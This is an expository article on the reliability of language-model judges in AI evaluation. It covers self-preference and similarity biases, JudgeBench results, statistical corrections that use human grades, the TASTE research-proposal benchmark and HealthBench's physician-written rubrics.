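When questions have checkable answers, researchers can check whether a judge was right to choose its own. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematics problems, MMLU and coding tasks, using pairs in which only one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B, a large model from Alibaba, chose its own answer in mathematics, it was correct 96.6% of the time. On MMLU and the coding tasks, the two strongest judges were right in 81% to 89% of such choices.

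But when Qwen's own mathematics answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both findings can hold because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. Suppose its answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 pairs, and it chooses itself in all 95 and in four of the other five. Then 95 of its 99 votes for itself are correct, but it chose wrongly in four of the five pairs where its opponent was right.

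Even those four mistakes may not be favouritism. A model that can't solve a problem may be fooled by anyone's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Only the extra votes for the judge's own answer count as self-preference:

| Judge and task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Votes for another model's | Excess |
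|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65% | about 42% | +23 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62% | about 43% | +19 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 33% | about 38% | −5 points |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47% | about 70% | −23 points |

Across their reproductions of four earlier studies, including those by Chen et al. and Panickssery et al., an average of only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this correction. The models differed widely, though, and several of the bigger ones kept a sizeable bias. The result for GPT-4 is weak evidence that GPT-4 disfavours its own writing, because it rests on 104 summaries and on GPT-5's judgements of which were worse.

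The other 89.6% is still a problem for anyone using the scores. A judge that accepts every model's wrong answers equally often doesn't favour itself, but it makes good and bad models look more alike. Having the judge reason before its verdict might help. Chen and colleagues found that this reduced votes for the judge's own wrong answers, but Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit once they applied their correction.

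### Comparing the judge with people and other judges

Letters and summaries have no answer key, so measuring self-preference on them requires human verdicts. PRIMEAPE, the November 2026 study by Mikhailov and colleagues that also measured length bias, compared each judge's verdicts with those of people and of six control judges from other model families.

The control judges are needed because models may share preferences that people don't. Suppose people prefer a model's answers in 50% of comparisons, control judges unrelated to the model prefer them in 58%, and a related judge prefers them in 62%. The related judge is 12 points above the human rate, but the control judges are eight points above it too, so only the remaining four points suggest that the related judge favors a related model.

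Nine of the 12 pairs of related models showed a positive effect, from 5.2 to 11.0 points. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Model that wrote the answers | Excess preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | +11.0 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | +10.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | −3.2 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | −7.0 points |

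GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers but not those of GPT-4, an older model from the same company. This shows that not every judge favours its developer's other models.

Answer length may explain much of the contrast. GPT-4's answers, which were in English, were the shortest of the five models' on average, while GPT-4o-mini's, which were in the other six languages, were the longest. Of the 12 judges, GPT-4o-mini also favored long answers the most relative to people. The controls remove preferences that the judges share, but not a preference that is unusually strong in one judge.

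The evidence for Claude is more convincing. Claude Sonnet 4 generally chose longer answers more often than people did, yet it still favoured answers from Claude models, which were among the shortest in every language. The effects were also larger for overall quality (5.7 points on average) and naturalness (5.3) than for safety (1.7).

### A judge from another family, or several judges

Using a judge from a different model family prevents a model from grading itself. It should also reduce preference leakage if the evaluator knows where the training data came from. But models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

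*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. The models answered 8,707 difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. Nine judges marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar each model was to each judge.

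Their measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracy. Suppose both models get 60% of four-option questions right and spread their mistakes evenly across the three wrong options. They would agree by chance on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4/3 = 41% of questions. If they actually agree on 70%, their similarity is 0.49.

The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice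 version and the smaller Qwen 41%. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, which makes an independent judge harder to find.

Another common proposal is to use a panel of judges from several companies. If one of three judges favours itself by nine points and the others are neutral, averaging their verdicts reduces the bias to three points. A panel can also correct random mistakes. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time. But if they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

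PRIMEAPE's judges were far from independent. The best five agreed with one another (average kappa 0.46) more than they agreed with people (0.28). In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human grader disagreed, so no vote among them could have matched the human, though some of these disagreements may be human mistakes. Judges from the same family agreed about as often as judges from different families.

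A majority vote of the five best judges matched the human verdict 68.2% of the time, slightly less than the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 68.8%. Panels of nine and twelve did worse, at 64.9% and 63.7%, probably because they included weaker judges. A panel may be fairer to a particular model without being more accurate overall, but Mikhailov and colleagues don't report whether their panels reduced self-preference.

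Soumik found a bias toward formatted answers that a panel of judge models would probably preserve. Four of the five judges in that study, from Google, Anthropic and Meta, strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human graders chose it 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, close to the human rate, but the other four would have outvoted it.

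Human grades can correct some of the biases that judges share. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on human-graded comparisons in which GPT-4 judged answers from models trained on the outputs of GPT models. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model than it wrongly favoured the opponent. The gap was initially 17.8 points. Changing the prompt or paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce it, and having GPT-4 reason before judging reduced it only to 15.6. Adjusting GPT-4's scores using a separate set of human-graded examples reduced it to 7.3.

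## JudgeBench and the limits of a judge's knowledge

Human grades can correct a model judge only if the graders know which answer is better. For a travel post they usually do, because the evaluator wants to measure readers' preferences. But a reader who can't check a long proof or a tax calculation may choose whichever answer looks more convincing, and a judge that closely matches such readers will share their mistakes.

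### What people like and what is correct

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) propose that a judge should consider three things in order: whether an answer follows the instructions, whether it is correct, and whether people like its style. If a user asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better reply than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't try to answer the question. "Madrid" should beat "Barcelona" however badly it is written, because style should decide only between answers that are both correct.

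A high agreement rate with human voters doesn't show that a judge follows this order. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple predictors that used only the surface form of two answers and matched 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. A judge could therefore agree with the voters fairly often without understanding either answer. The voters may still have had good reasons for their choices, since better answers can also look different.

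The same study tested whether judges detect small changes in meaning. An edit might extend a claim that a method may improve results in one river basin to all basins, or it might change only the wording. The researchers set seven judges' thresholds so that harmless edits left 94.5% of verdicts unchanged. At that setting, the judges changed their verdicts after only 31.9% of the edits that human annotators said overstated a claim.

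### Pairs with one right answer

JudgeBench uses questions with answer keys, so its results don't depend on human taste. It has 350 pairs of answers, each with one that is right and one that contains a subtle mistake. The questions cover general knowledge (154 pairs, from MMLU-Pro), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42).

To make the pairs, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times and checked the answers automatically. They kept only the questions it had answered both correctly and incorrectly, then paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both, differences in style give the judge little help, and a judge's preference for its own writing can't favour either answer. They also used GPT-4o mini to find answers that had failed the automatic check only because of their formatting, and removed them.

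Each judge sees every pair of answers in both orders. It earns the point if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. If it picks a different answer when the order is reversed, it earns nothing.

GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt that requested only a preference, and 56.6% with Arena-Hard's prompt, which has the judge write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues describe this as only slightly better than guessing, which is true if a guessing judge picks one answer per pair and keeps to it in both orders, since that judge would score 50%. A judge that guessed again for each order would be right in both only 25% of the time. GPT-4o's score may therefore understate its ability, though it still failed on nearly half the pairs. JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained specifically as a judge, scored 25.1%.

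The researchers then asked whether checking an answer is easier than finding one. They had four models solve the same questions from scratch, using the Arena-Hard prompt when the models acted as judges. These are the scores in percent:

| Model | Solving, all | Judging, all | Solving, maths | Judging, maths | Solving, coding | Judging, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
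| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

Models that were better at solving the questions were generally also better at judging the answers. Mathematics was easier to judge than to solve, perhaps because a judge can see a false step in the written solution. Coding tasks were harder to judge than to solve. Claude could write a working program for 88% of them but often couldn't tell a working program from a broken one by reading them. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because there were only 56 mathematics pairs and 42 coding pairs, but all four models show the same pattern.

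Models that reason at length before answering did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its low reasoning setting and 80.9% at its high one.

### The 2026 re-test

In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues ran JudgeBench on the same 21 judges they had tested on MT-Bench. The table shows some of the results:

| Judge | Agreement with the key, JudgeBench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
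| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.1% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 0.84 | 0.51 |

The later study took one verdict per pair and left out ties, which is more lenient than requiring the right answer in both orders, so GPT-4o's 66.7% is not an improvement on its 56.6% from 2024. GPT-4o can be compared fairly with the newer judges in the table, and they show large progress. GPT-4o judged about one pair in three wrongly, and Claude Opus 4.6 about one in 23.

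This progress barely shows on MT-Bench, where disagreement among the human voters limits every judge's score. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so anyone who chose it for its agreement with people would have been using one of the worst judges of correctness.

The top two judges, Gemini and Claude, are too close to rank. Gemini agreed with the key slightly more often but had a lower kappa, which shouldn't happen when both are scored against the same evenly split key. The kappa probably includes ties or missing verdicts that the agreement rate leaves out. A judge that misses about 15 of 350 pairs has little room left to improve on this test.

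The re-test shows that the best judges of 2026 could spot GPT-4o's mistakes on hard exam questions. It is weaker evidence on whether they can spot the mistakes of models as strong as themselves. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt the test from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. A version built from Claude Opus 4.6's right and wrong answers would probably be much harder for Opus 4.6 than one built from GPT-4o's. The source questions had been public since 2024, so newer judges may have been trained on some of them.

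### Questions the judge can't answer

An overall score can hide the questions on which a judge is useless, so *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's verdicts on questions it could answer with its verdicts on those it couldn't.

The study used 160 new questions on business and finance, each of which took an expert about an hour to write, and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 answers as right, wrong or unsure, with a human-written solution to consult. The researchers discarded the 13% of answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

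The judges then chose between a right and a wrong answer under three conditions: with no reference answer, with one they had written themselves, and with one by a human expert. These are their kappas with the analysts' verdicts:

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own | Could answer: human | Couldn't answer: no reference | Couldn't answer: own | Couldn't answer: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
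| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o judged responses well on questions it could answer itself and poorly on the rest. Phi-4 did slightly worse than chance on questions it couldn't answer. GPT-4o had answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so its average as a judge mostly reflected the questions where it least needed a reference.

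Writing its own reference answer helped a judge only when that answer was likely to be right. This limits the remedy that had worked for GPT-4 in 2023, when writing a solution first made it better at grading math answers. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One gives the area of a triangle as zero instead of 3, because GPT-4 dropped a minus sign and concluded that the three corners lay on a straight line.

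Giving each judge a human reference raised its kappa, most of all on the questions it couldn't answer. The questions were therefore clear enough to grade. Part of the gain may come from the analysts using the same solutions to mark the answers, but examiners should mark from solutions when questions have a definite result.

The correctness of the reference mattered more than who wrote it. GPT-4o's own solutions worked nearly as well as human ones once people had confirmed they were correct. An incorrect reference could be worse than none, because judges rejected correct answers that contradicted it. Checking a model's solutions takes less work than writing new ones, but Krumdick and colleagues warn that a judge given its own solution as a reference becomes more lenient towards its own answers.

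### Working back from the judge's mistakes

Even without a reference answer for every question, an evaluator can measure how often the judge is wrong and adjust the total. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (April 2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, whereas most evaluators, according to the paper, either treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or correct them informally.

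The simplest version needs two rates. Let *a* be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *r* the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a model is truly right in a share *t* of cases, the judge will pass

reported rate = *t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *r*)

The same formula gave a model's score under SWE-bench Pro's faulty tests. Solving it for *t* gives

*t* = (reported rate + *r* − 1) / (*a* + *r* − 1)

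Suppose a judge passes 72% of a model's answers, and a check against human grades shows that it accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. The true share of right answers is then (0.72 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.52/0.70, or about 74%. The judge's pass rate is slightly too low because it wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly passed.

The result is sensitive to the two rates. If the judge really accepts 85% of right answers instead of 90%, the model's true score is 80%, not 74%. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers in the human check, the standard errors of the rates are 3 and 4 points, and the 95% interval for the true score runs from about 67% to 81%, however many answers the judge grades. Reporting 74% without the interval would hide this uncertainty.

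### How a good judge can reverse a ranking

Judges' error rates also differ from one model to the next. Suppose the same judge grades two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are truly right | 60% | 64% |
| Right answers the judge accepts | 90% | 85% |
| Wrong answers the judge rejects | 70% | 85% |
| Judge's agreement with the truth | 82% | 85% |
| Share the judge reports as right | 66% | 60% |

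The judge's score for model A is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 66%, and its score for B is 0.64 × 0.85 + 0.36 × 0.15 ≈ 60%. B is four points better but scores six points lower. This could happen if A's wrong answers were unusually fluent. Correcting both scores with the same pair of error rates would still leave A ahead, so the evaluator has to measure the rates separately for each model.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if an evaluator knows only that a judge agrees with the truth 85% of the time, the judge's score for a model could be 15 points too high or too low. The evaluator could be sure of the order of two models only if they were more than 30 points apart. To rank models that differ by a point or two using the agreement rate alone, the evaluator would need a judge that agrees with the truth more than 99% of the time.

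That is the worst case, but the danger is greatest when the models are better than the judge. A judge might get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and mark other models' answers by comparing them with its own. Model X gets the same 80 right and five more, so it matches the judge on those 80 and on the 15 that both get wrong, and scores 95%. Model Y gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so it matches the judge on only 85 questions and scores 85%. The better model scores lower because the judge marks each extra correct answer as wrong.

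Real models don't overlap so neatly. But when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's responses as the answer key for MMLU, the order of the ten best models changed a great deal, even though 79% of those responses were right.

### Correcting the scores with a small human sample

A method called prediction-powered inference corrects each model's score without assuming that the judge treats all models alike. The judge grades a large number of a model's answers, and people grade a small random sample that the judge grades too. The corrected score is

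judge's average on the large set + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the sample

Suppose the judge grades 5,000 answers from each of the two models above, and people grade another 300 from each. In model A's human-graded sample, the judge would typically pass 36 wrong answers and reject 18 right ones. It overstates A's score by 18 answers, or six points, so the corrected score drops from 66% to 60%. In B's sample, it would pass about 16 wrong answers and reject about 29 right ones. It understates B's score by about four points, so the corrected score is 64%, which correctly ranks B above A.

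It isn't yet certain, though. The variance of a corrected score, which is the square of its standard error, is

(variance of the judge's grades)/*N* + (variance of the judge's errors)/*n*

where *N* is the number of answers in the large set and *n* the number that people graded. More judging shrinks only the first part. Here the standard errors are 2.5 points for A and 2.3 for B, so the 95% interval for B's lead is four points plus or minus nearly seven. To make the lead twice its standard error, people would have to grade more than 1,000 answers from each model.

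An evaluator who uses this method should therefore publish the interval for the gap as well as for each score, and state how many answers people graded and how those answers were chosen. If people graded only answers that looked suspicious, for example, the correction would be misleading unless the formula accounted for that selection.

With human grades alone, the standard errors in this example would be about 2.8 points each, so the judge's 5,000 verdicts reduced them only modestly. A very unreliable judge would make the estimate worse than one from human grades alone. Dorner and colleagues describe a weighted version that avoids this by relying less on the judge when its grades track the human ones poorly.

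### Why the judge saves at most half of the human grades

Dorner and colleagues asked how much any correction of this kind could save. They proved that when each answer is either right or wrong, no unbiased method can beat the weighted version. The most that the judge can do is multiply the value of each human grade by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones for the model under test. For model A, ρ² is 0.385, so even unlimited judging makes 300 human grades worth only about 490.

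Their main theorem concerns a judge whose agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's score. In that case, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the multiplier is at most 2. An evaluator who would have needed 1,000 human grades still needs at least 500, however many answers the judge marks.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how many of a model's 100 answers are wrong. Ten are, and the judge makes ten mistakes in marking them all. At best, it catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten right ones. Only half of its rejections are real errors, and people have to check the answers to find that out. Here ρ² is 0.44, and the number of human grades needed falls from 1,000 to about 560. If the judge instead misses five wrong answers and rejects five right ones, ρ² is 0.20 and the number falls only to about 800. The judge is correct on 90% of the answers in both cases.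 A judge that passed every answer would also be correct on 90%, but it wouldn't reduce the number of human grades needed.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Grades are yes or no. For a judge that gives a probability instead, the researchers proved a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference.
- People grade a random sample. Sampling separately from easy and hard questions may do somewhat better, though in the researchers' tests of leading models, adding a judge to such a sample still rarely did more than double the value of the human grades.
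- The correction must be unbiased, and it can't use a model of how the judge's mistakes depend on the question.
- Marking an answer is about as hard as producing one.

The last assumption matters most. JudgeBench's results fit it on average, but not in mathematics, where the models of 2024 were better at judging answers than at solving problems. If the judge makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit rises from 2 to 10. A reference answer or a set of tests can raise the limit in this way, as can using a strong judge on a weak model. The theorem is therefore a problem mainly for measuring a new model that may be better than every available judge.

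In practice, the savings were usually below the limit. On MMLU and MT-Bench, the multiplier usually stayed under 2 even when the judge was better than the model it graded. The exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed rarely found that a judge added more than 50% to the value of the human grades.

Evaluators who want to know only whether a judge is good enough to use may need fewer human grades. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) chooses which answers people grade by first comparing the judge with other models. It draws 20 random samples and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them over the whole set. People then grade that sample. Across 15 datasets, this method needed 32.5% fewer human grades than a single random sample. The resulting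 estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased, but its error is typically smaller. The method works only if a sample that is typical of the judge's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement with people.

### Judging research proposals

All of these corrections need someone who knows which answers are right. Nobody can be sure whether a research proposal is good until someone has done the research, and often not even then. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could at least predict which proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The three work at or with Anthropic, which hopes to automate some AI safety research and would need a way to tell good proposals from bad ones.

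Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

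Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time, in pairs chosen because the preference was clear. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers had agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is close to chance, so a model would have had little to predict. The 77% estimate also combines scores from people who often hadn't read both proposals. In the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

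Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, at 60%, and the lowest scored about 41%. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. If all 19 models had guessed, the luckiest would be expected to score close to 60%, so Fable 5's 60% is weak evidence that it has any skill at this. Better evidence is that its score rose as it reasoned for longer, from 48% to 60% in this test and from 46% to 58% in a separate test where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both tests.

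Some of the failures occurred because the models often ignored an instruction, also given to the researchers, not to reward a proposal for sticking closely to the question that prompted it. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Swapping the order of the two proposals also moved some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points.

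A commenter on the version of *TASTE* on the online forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. More time might raise both scores or change which proposals the researchers preferred.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

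## HealthBench, where a model applies physicians' criteria

In the *TASTE* study, the researchers and the models had to decide for themselves what made a proposal good. Judging is easier when experts first write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, because the judge then only has to check whether an answer meets each criterion. Once the rubric is written, anyone can use it to grade new models without the experts' help. This saves a lot of money in medicine, where an oncologist's time can cost $500 an hour, according to Unell and colleagues.

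HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, applies this idea on a large scale. *Dissecting HealthBench*, a study of its contents, counts 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. Most of the conversations are synthetic. According to *Medmarks* (2026), physicians listed situations worth testing and a language model turned them into dialogues. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that other conversations came from people trying to make models fail.

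Most criteria apply to only one conversation. Another 34, called consensus criteria, cover behaviour that matters in many conversations, such as telling someone to go to hospital in an emergency. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judges which criteria each answer meets.

### From four verdicts to a score

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults. Suppose a user writes: "My father's face is drooping on one side and his speech is slurred. Should he sleep it off?" The tested model replies that these may be signs of a stroke, that the user should call an ambulance now, and that an aspirin will help in the meantime. Aspirin is risky here because the stroke may be a bleed. An invented rubric might give these results:

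| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance immediately | +10 | Yes | +10 |
| Names stroke as a possible cause | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Tells the user to note when the symptoms began | +5 | No | 0 |
| Recommends aspirin before a doctor has seen the patient | −8 | Yes | −8 |

An answer's score is its total points divided by the sum of the positive points, which is the most it could earn. Here it is 7/20, or 35%. Without the aspirin, it would be 75%. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, or zero if that average is negative.

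When the physicians set the points, they decided how bad the aspirin is compared with the missing advice about timing, so the grader's task never includes that judgment.

### Checking the grader against physicians

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians on the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the physicians' verdicts. In total, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, an answer and a criterion. Two physicians graded nearly every case.

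The physicians said "met" 77% of the time, and raw agreement can mislead when verdicts are so lopsided. OpenAI used a measure called macro F1, which gives the two verdicts equal weight. For "met", the calculation is

F1 = 2 × (cases both call met) / (cases the grader calls met + cases the physician calls met)

Macro F1 is the average of this figure and the corresponding figure for "not met". A grader that marked every criterion "met" would get 0.87 for the first and 0 for the second, an average of 0.435.

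GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. For a comparison, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, a study of open medical models, used OpenAI's method to score each physician against the others and got 0.672. They also tested Google's Gemma 4 31B. The last two columns below are estimates that assume each grader says "met" 77% of the time, except in the bottom row:

| Grader | Macro F1 | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa |
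|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.709 | about 79% | about 0.42 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.698 | about 79% | about 0.40 |
| Another physician | 0.672 | about 77% | about 0.34 |
| Always "met" | 0.435 | 77% | 0 |

GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another, though agreement was not high in either case. The physicians' score for agreement with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the subject. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which limits how well any grader can score.

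### What the check leaves out

The comparison shows that GPT-4.1 can apply a shared criterion about as well as a physician can. It covers only 34 criteria, though, and the other 48,500 or so may be easier or harder to apply. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found signs that graders treat the two kinds differently. They had two open models grade answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and set the scores beside those OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1:

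| Grader | All of HealthBench | 1,000 hardest conversations | Consensus criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma and GPT-4.1 agree with physicians almost equally well on the consensus criteria, yet the overall scores they give differ by seven points. Gemma was stricter on the consensus criteria and more lenient on the rest. GPT-4.1 graded a separate set of answers, but Gemma and Qwen graded the same answers and still differed by 9.4 points. No single correction can convert one grader's scores into another's, which is a problem for anyone who must replace GPT-4.1 when OpenAI retires it.

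The check also doesn't test whether the criteria are right. If physicians left something important out of a rubric, even a perfect grader would not score it. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted criteria without recording why one mattered more than another, and that the criteria are not tied to medical evidence. *GAPS* generates its own criteria from clinical guidelines, which makes them easier to trace, but guidelines may include little about how to answer a frightened relative.

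### Credit for saying more

A rubric that mostly lists things to mention gives higher scores to answers that mention more of them. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model, on medical questions, its HealthBench score rose from 39.4 to 49.3, and its average answer grew from 3,250 characters to 5,061. Across the models they trained, the largest gains were in completeness. In the four models whose completeness improved most, it rose by 19 to 32 points, while accuracy rose by four to seven.

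OpenAI's published code includes a length correction that subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. An answer of 5,061 characters loses nine points, so the trained Apertus drops to 40.3. The untrained version drops to 35.7, so less than half of the original gain from training remains. The correction can also change a ranking. The team's version of Gemma 3 led Google's medical model MedGemma by 1.4 points before the correction and trailed it by 2.2 points afterward.

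AlpacaEval estimates the effect of length separately for each model, whereas this correction applies the same length penalty to every model. Both can lower the score of a longer answer that is more useful.

A Chinese benchmark, *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), offers more evidence that rubrics reward coverage. Each of its 2,500 cases has 30 yes-or-no criteria. Eleven leading models met 60.2% of the generic criteria, such as including a disclaimer, but only 38.8% of those about the case's medical content. An average over all 30 therefore makes a model look better at medicine than it is. The benchmark's main score gives no credit for the first nine criteria an answer meets.

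The threshold of ten is based on how physicians scored when they answered 285 of the cases themselves. Other physicians found that these answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria. The models met between 12 and 16, even though their grader, GPT-5.1, was stricter than the physician graders. The models may give better advice than hospital doctors, but it seems at least as likely that doctors don't write down everything a rubric lists.

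The same doubt applies to OpenAI's most publicised result. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve the answers of OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them, but that by April 2025 GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians without help. Doctors do not normally write long chat replies as part of their work.

### Why physicians disagree

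If experts can't agree on whether an answer meets a criterion, the criterion may be too vague. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes how two physicians reviewed the rubrics for 200 HealthBench conversations and kept only criteria with a clear and clinically meaningful pass or fail. They removed criteria about style, such as conciseness. After the review, eight conversations had no criteria left.

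Vague wording is only a small part of the explanation, however. Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 15.8% of the variation in physicians' verdicts to the choice of criterion and 2.4% to consistent differences between strict and lenient physicians. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance, which the data can't separate because no physician graded the same case twice.

HealthBench did find one cause of disagreement that benchmark designers can address. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which the user had left out information or phrased the question ambiguously, compared with 13.4% of cases in which the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Clearer questions should therefore reduce disagreement, though the differences between these types of case explained only about 3% of the variation.

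### An OpenAI grader for OpenAI models

On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 grades its own answers as well as those of other OpenAI models and competitors' models, which creates a risk of self-preference. Yes-or-no criteria leave less room for this bias than asking which answer is better. GPT-4.1 also showed no special leniency toward OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, giving it a lower overall score than Google's and Alibaba's graders did. But scores for one model can't rule out that GPT-4.1 is even stricter with other companies' models.

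The successor, HealthBench Professional, came out in April 2026 and uses conversations with clinicians. At least three physicians reviewed every example, and the score includes a penalty for length, according to a summary by OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). The grader is GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

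| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |

Self-preference is unlikely to explain the 11-point gap between the first two rows, because GPT-5.4 wrote both sets of answers. It could easily explain GPT-5.4's 1.1-point lead over Claude.

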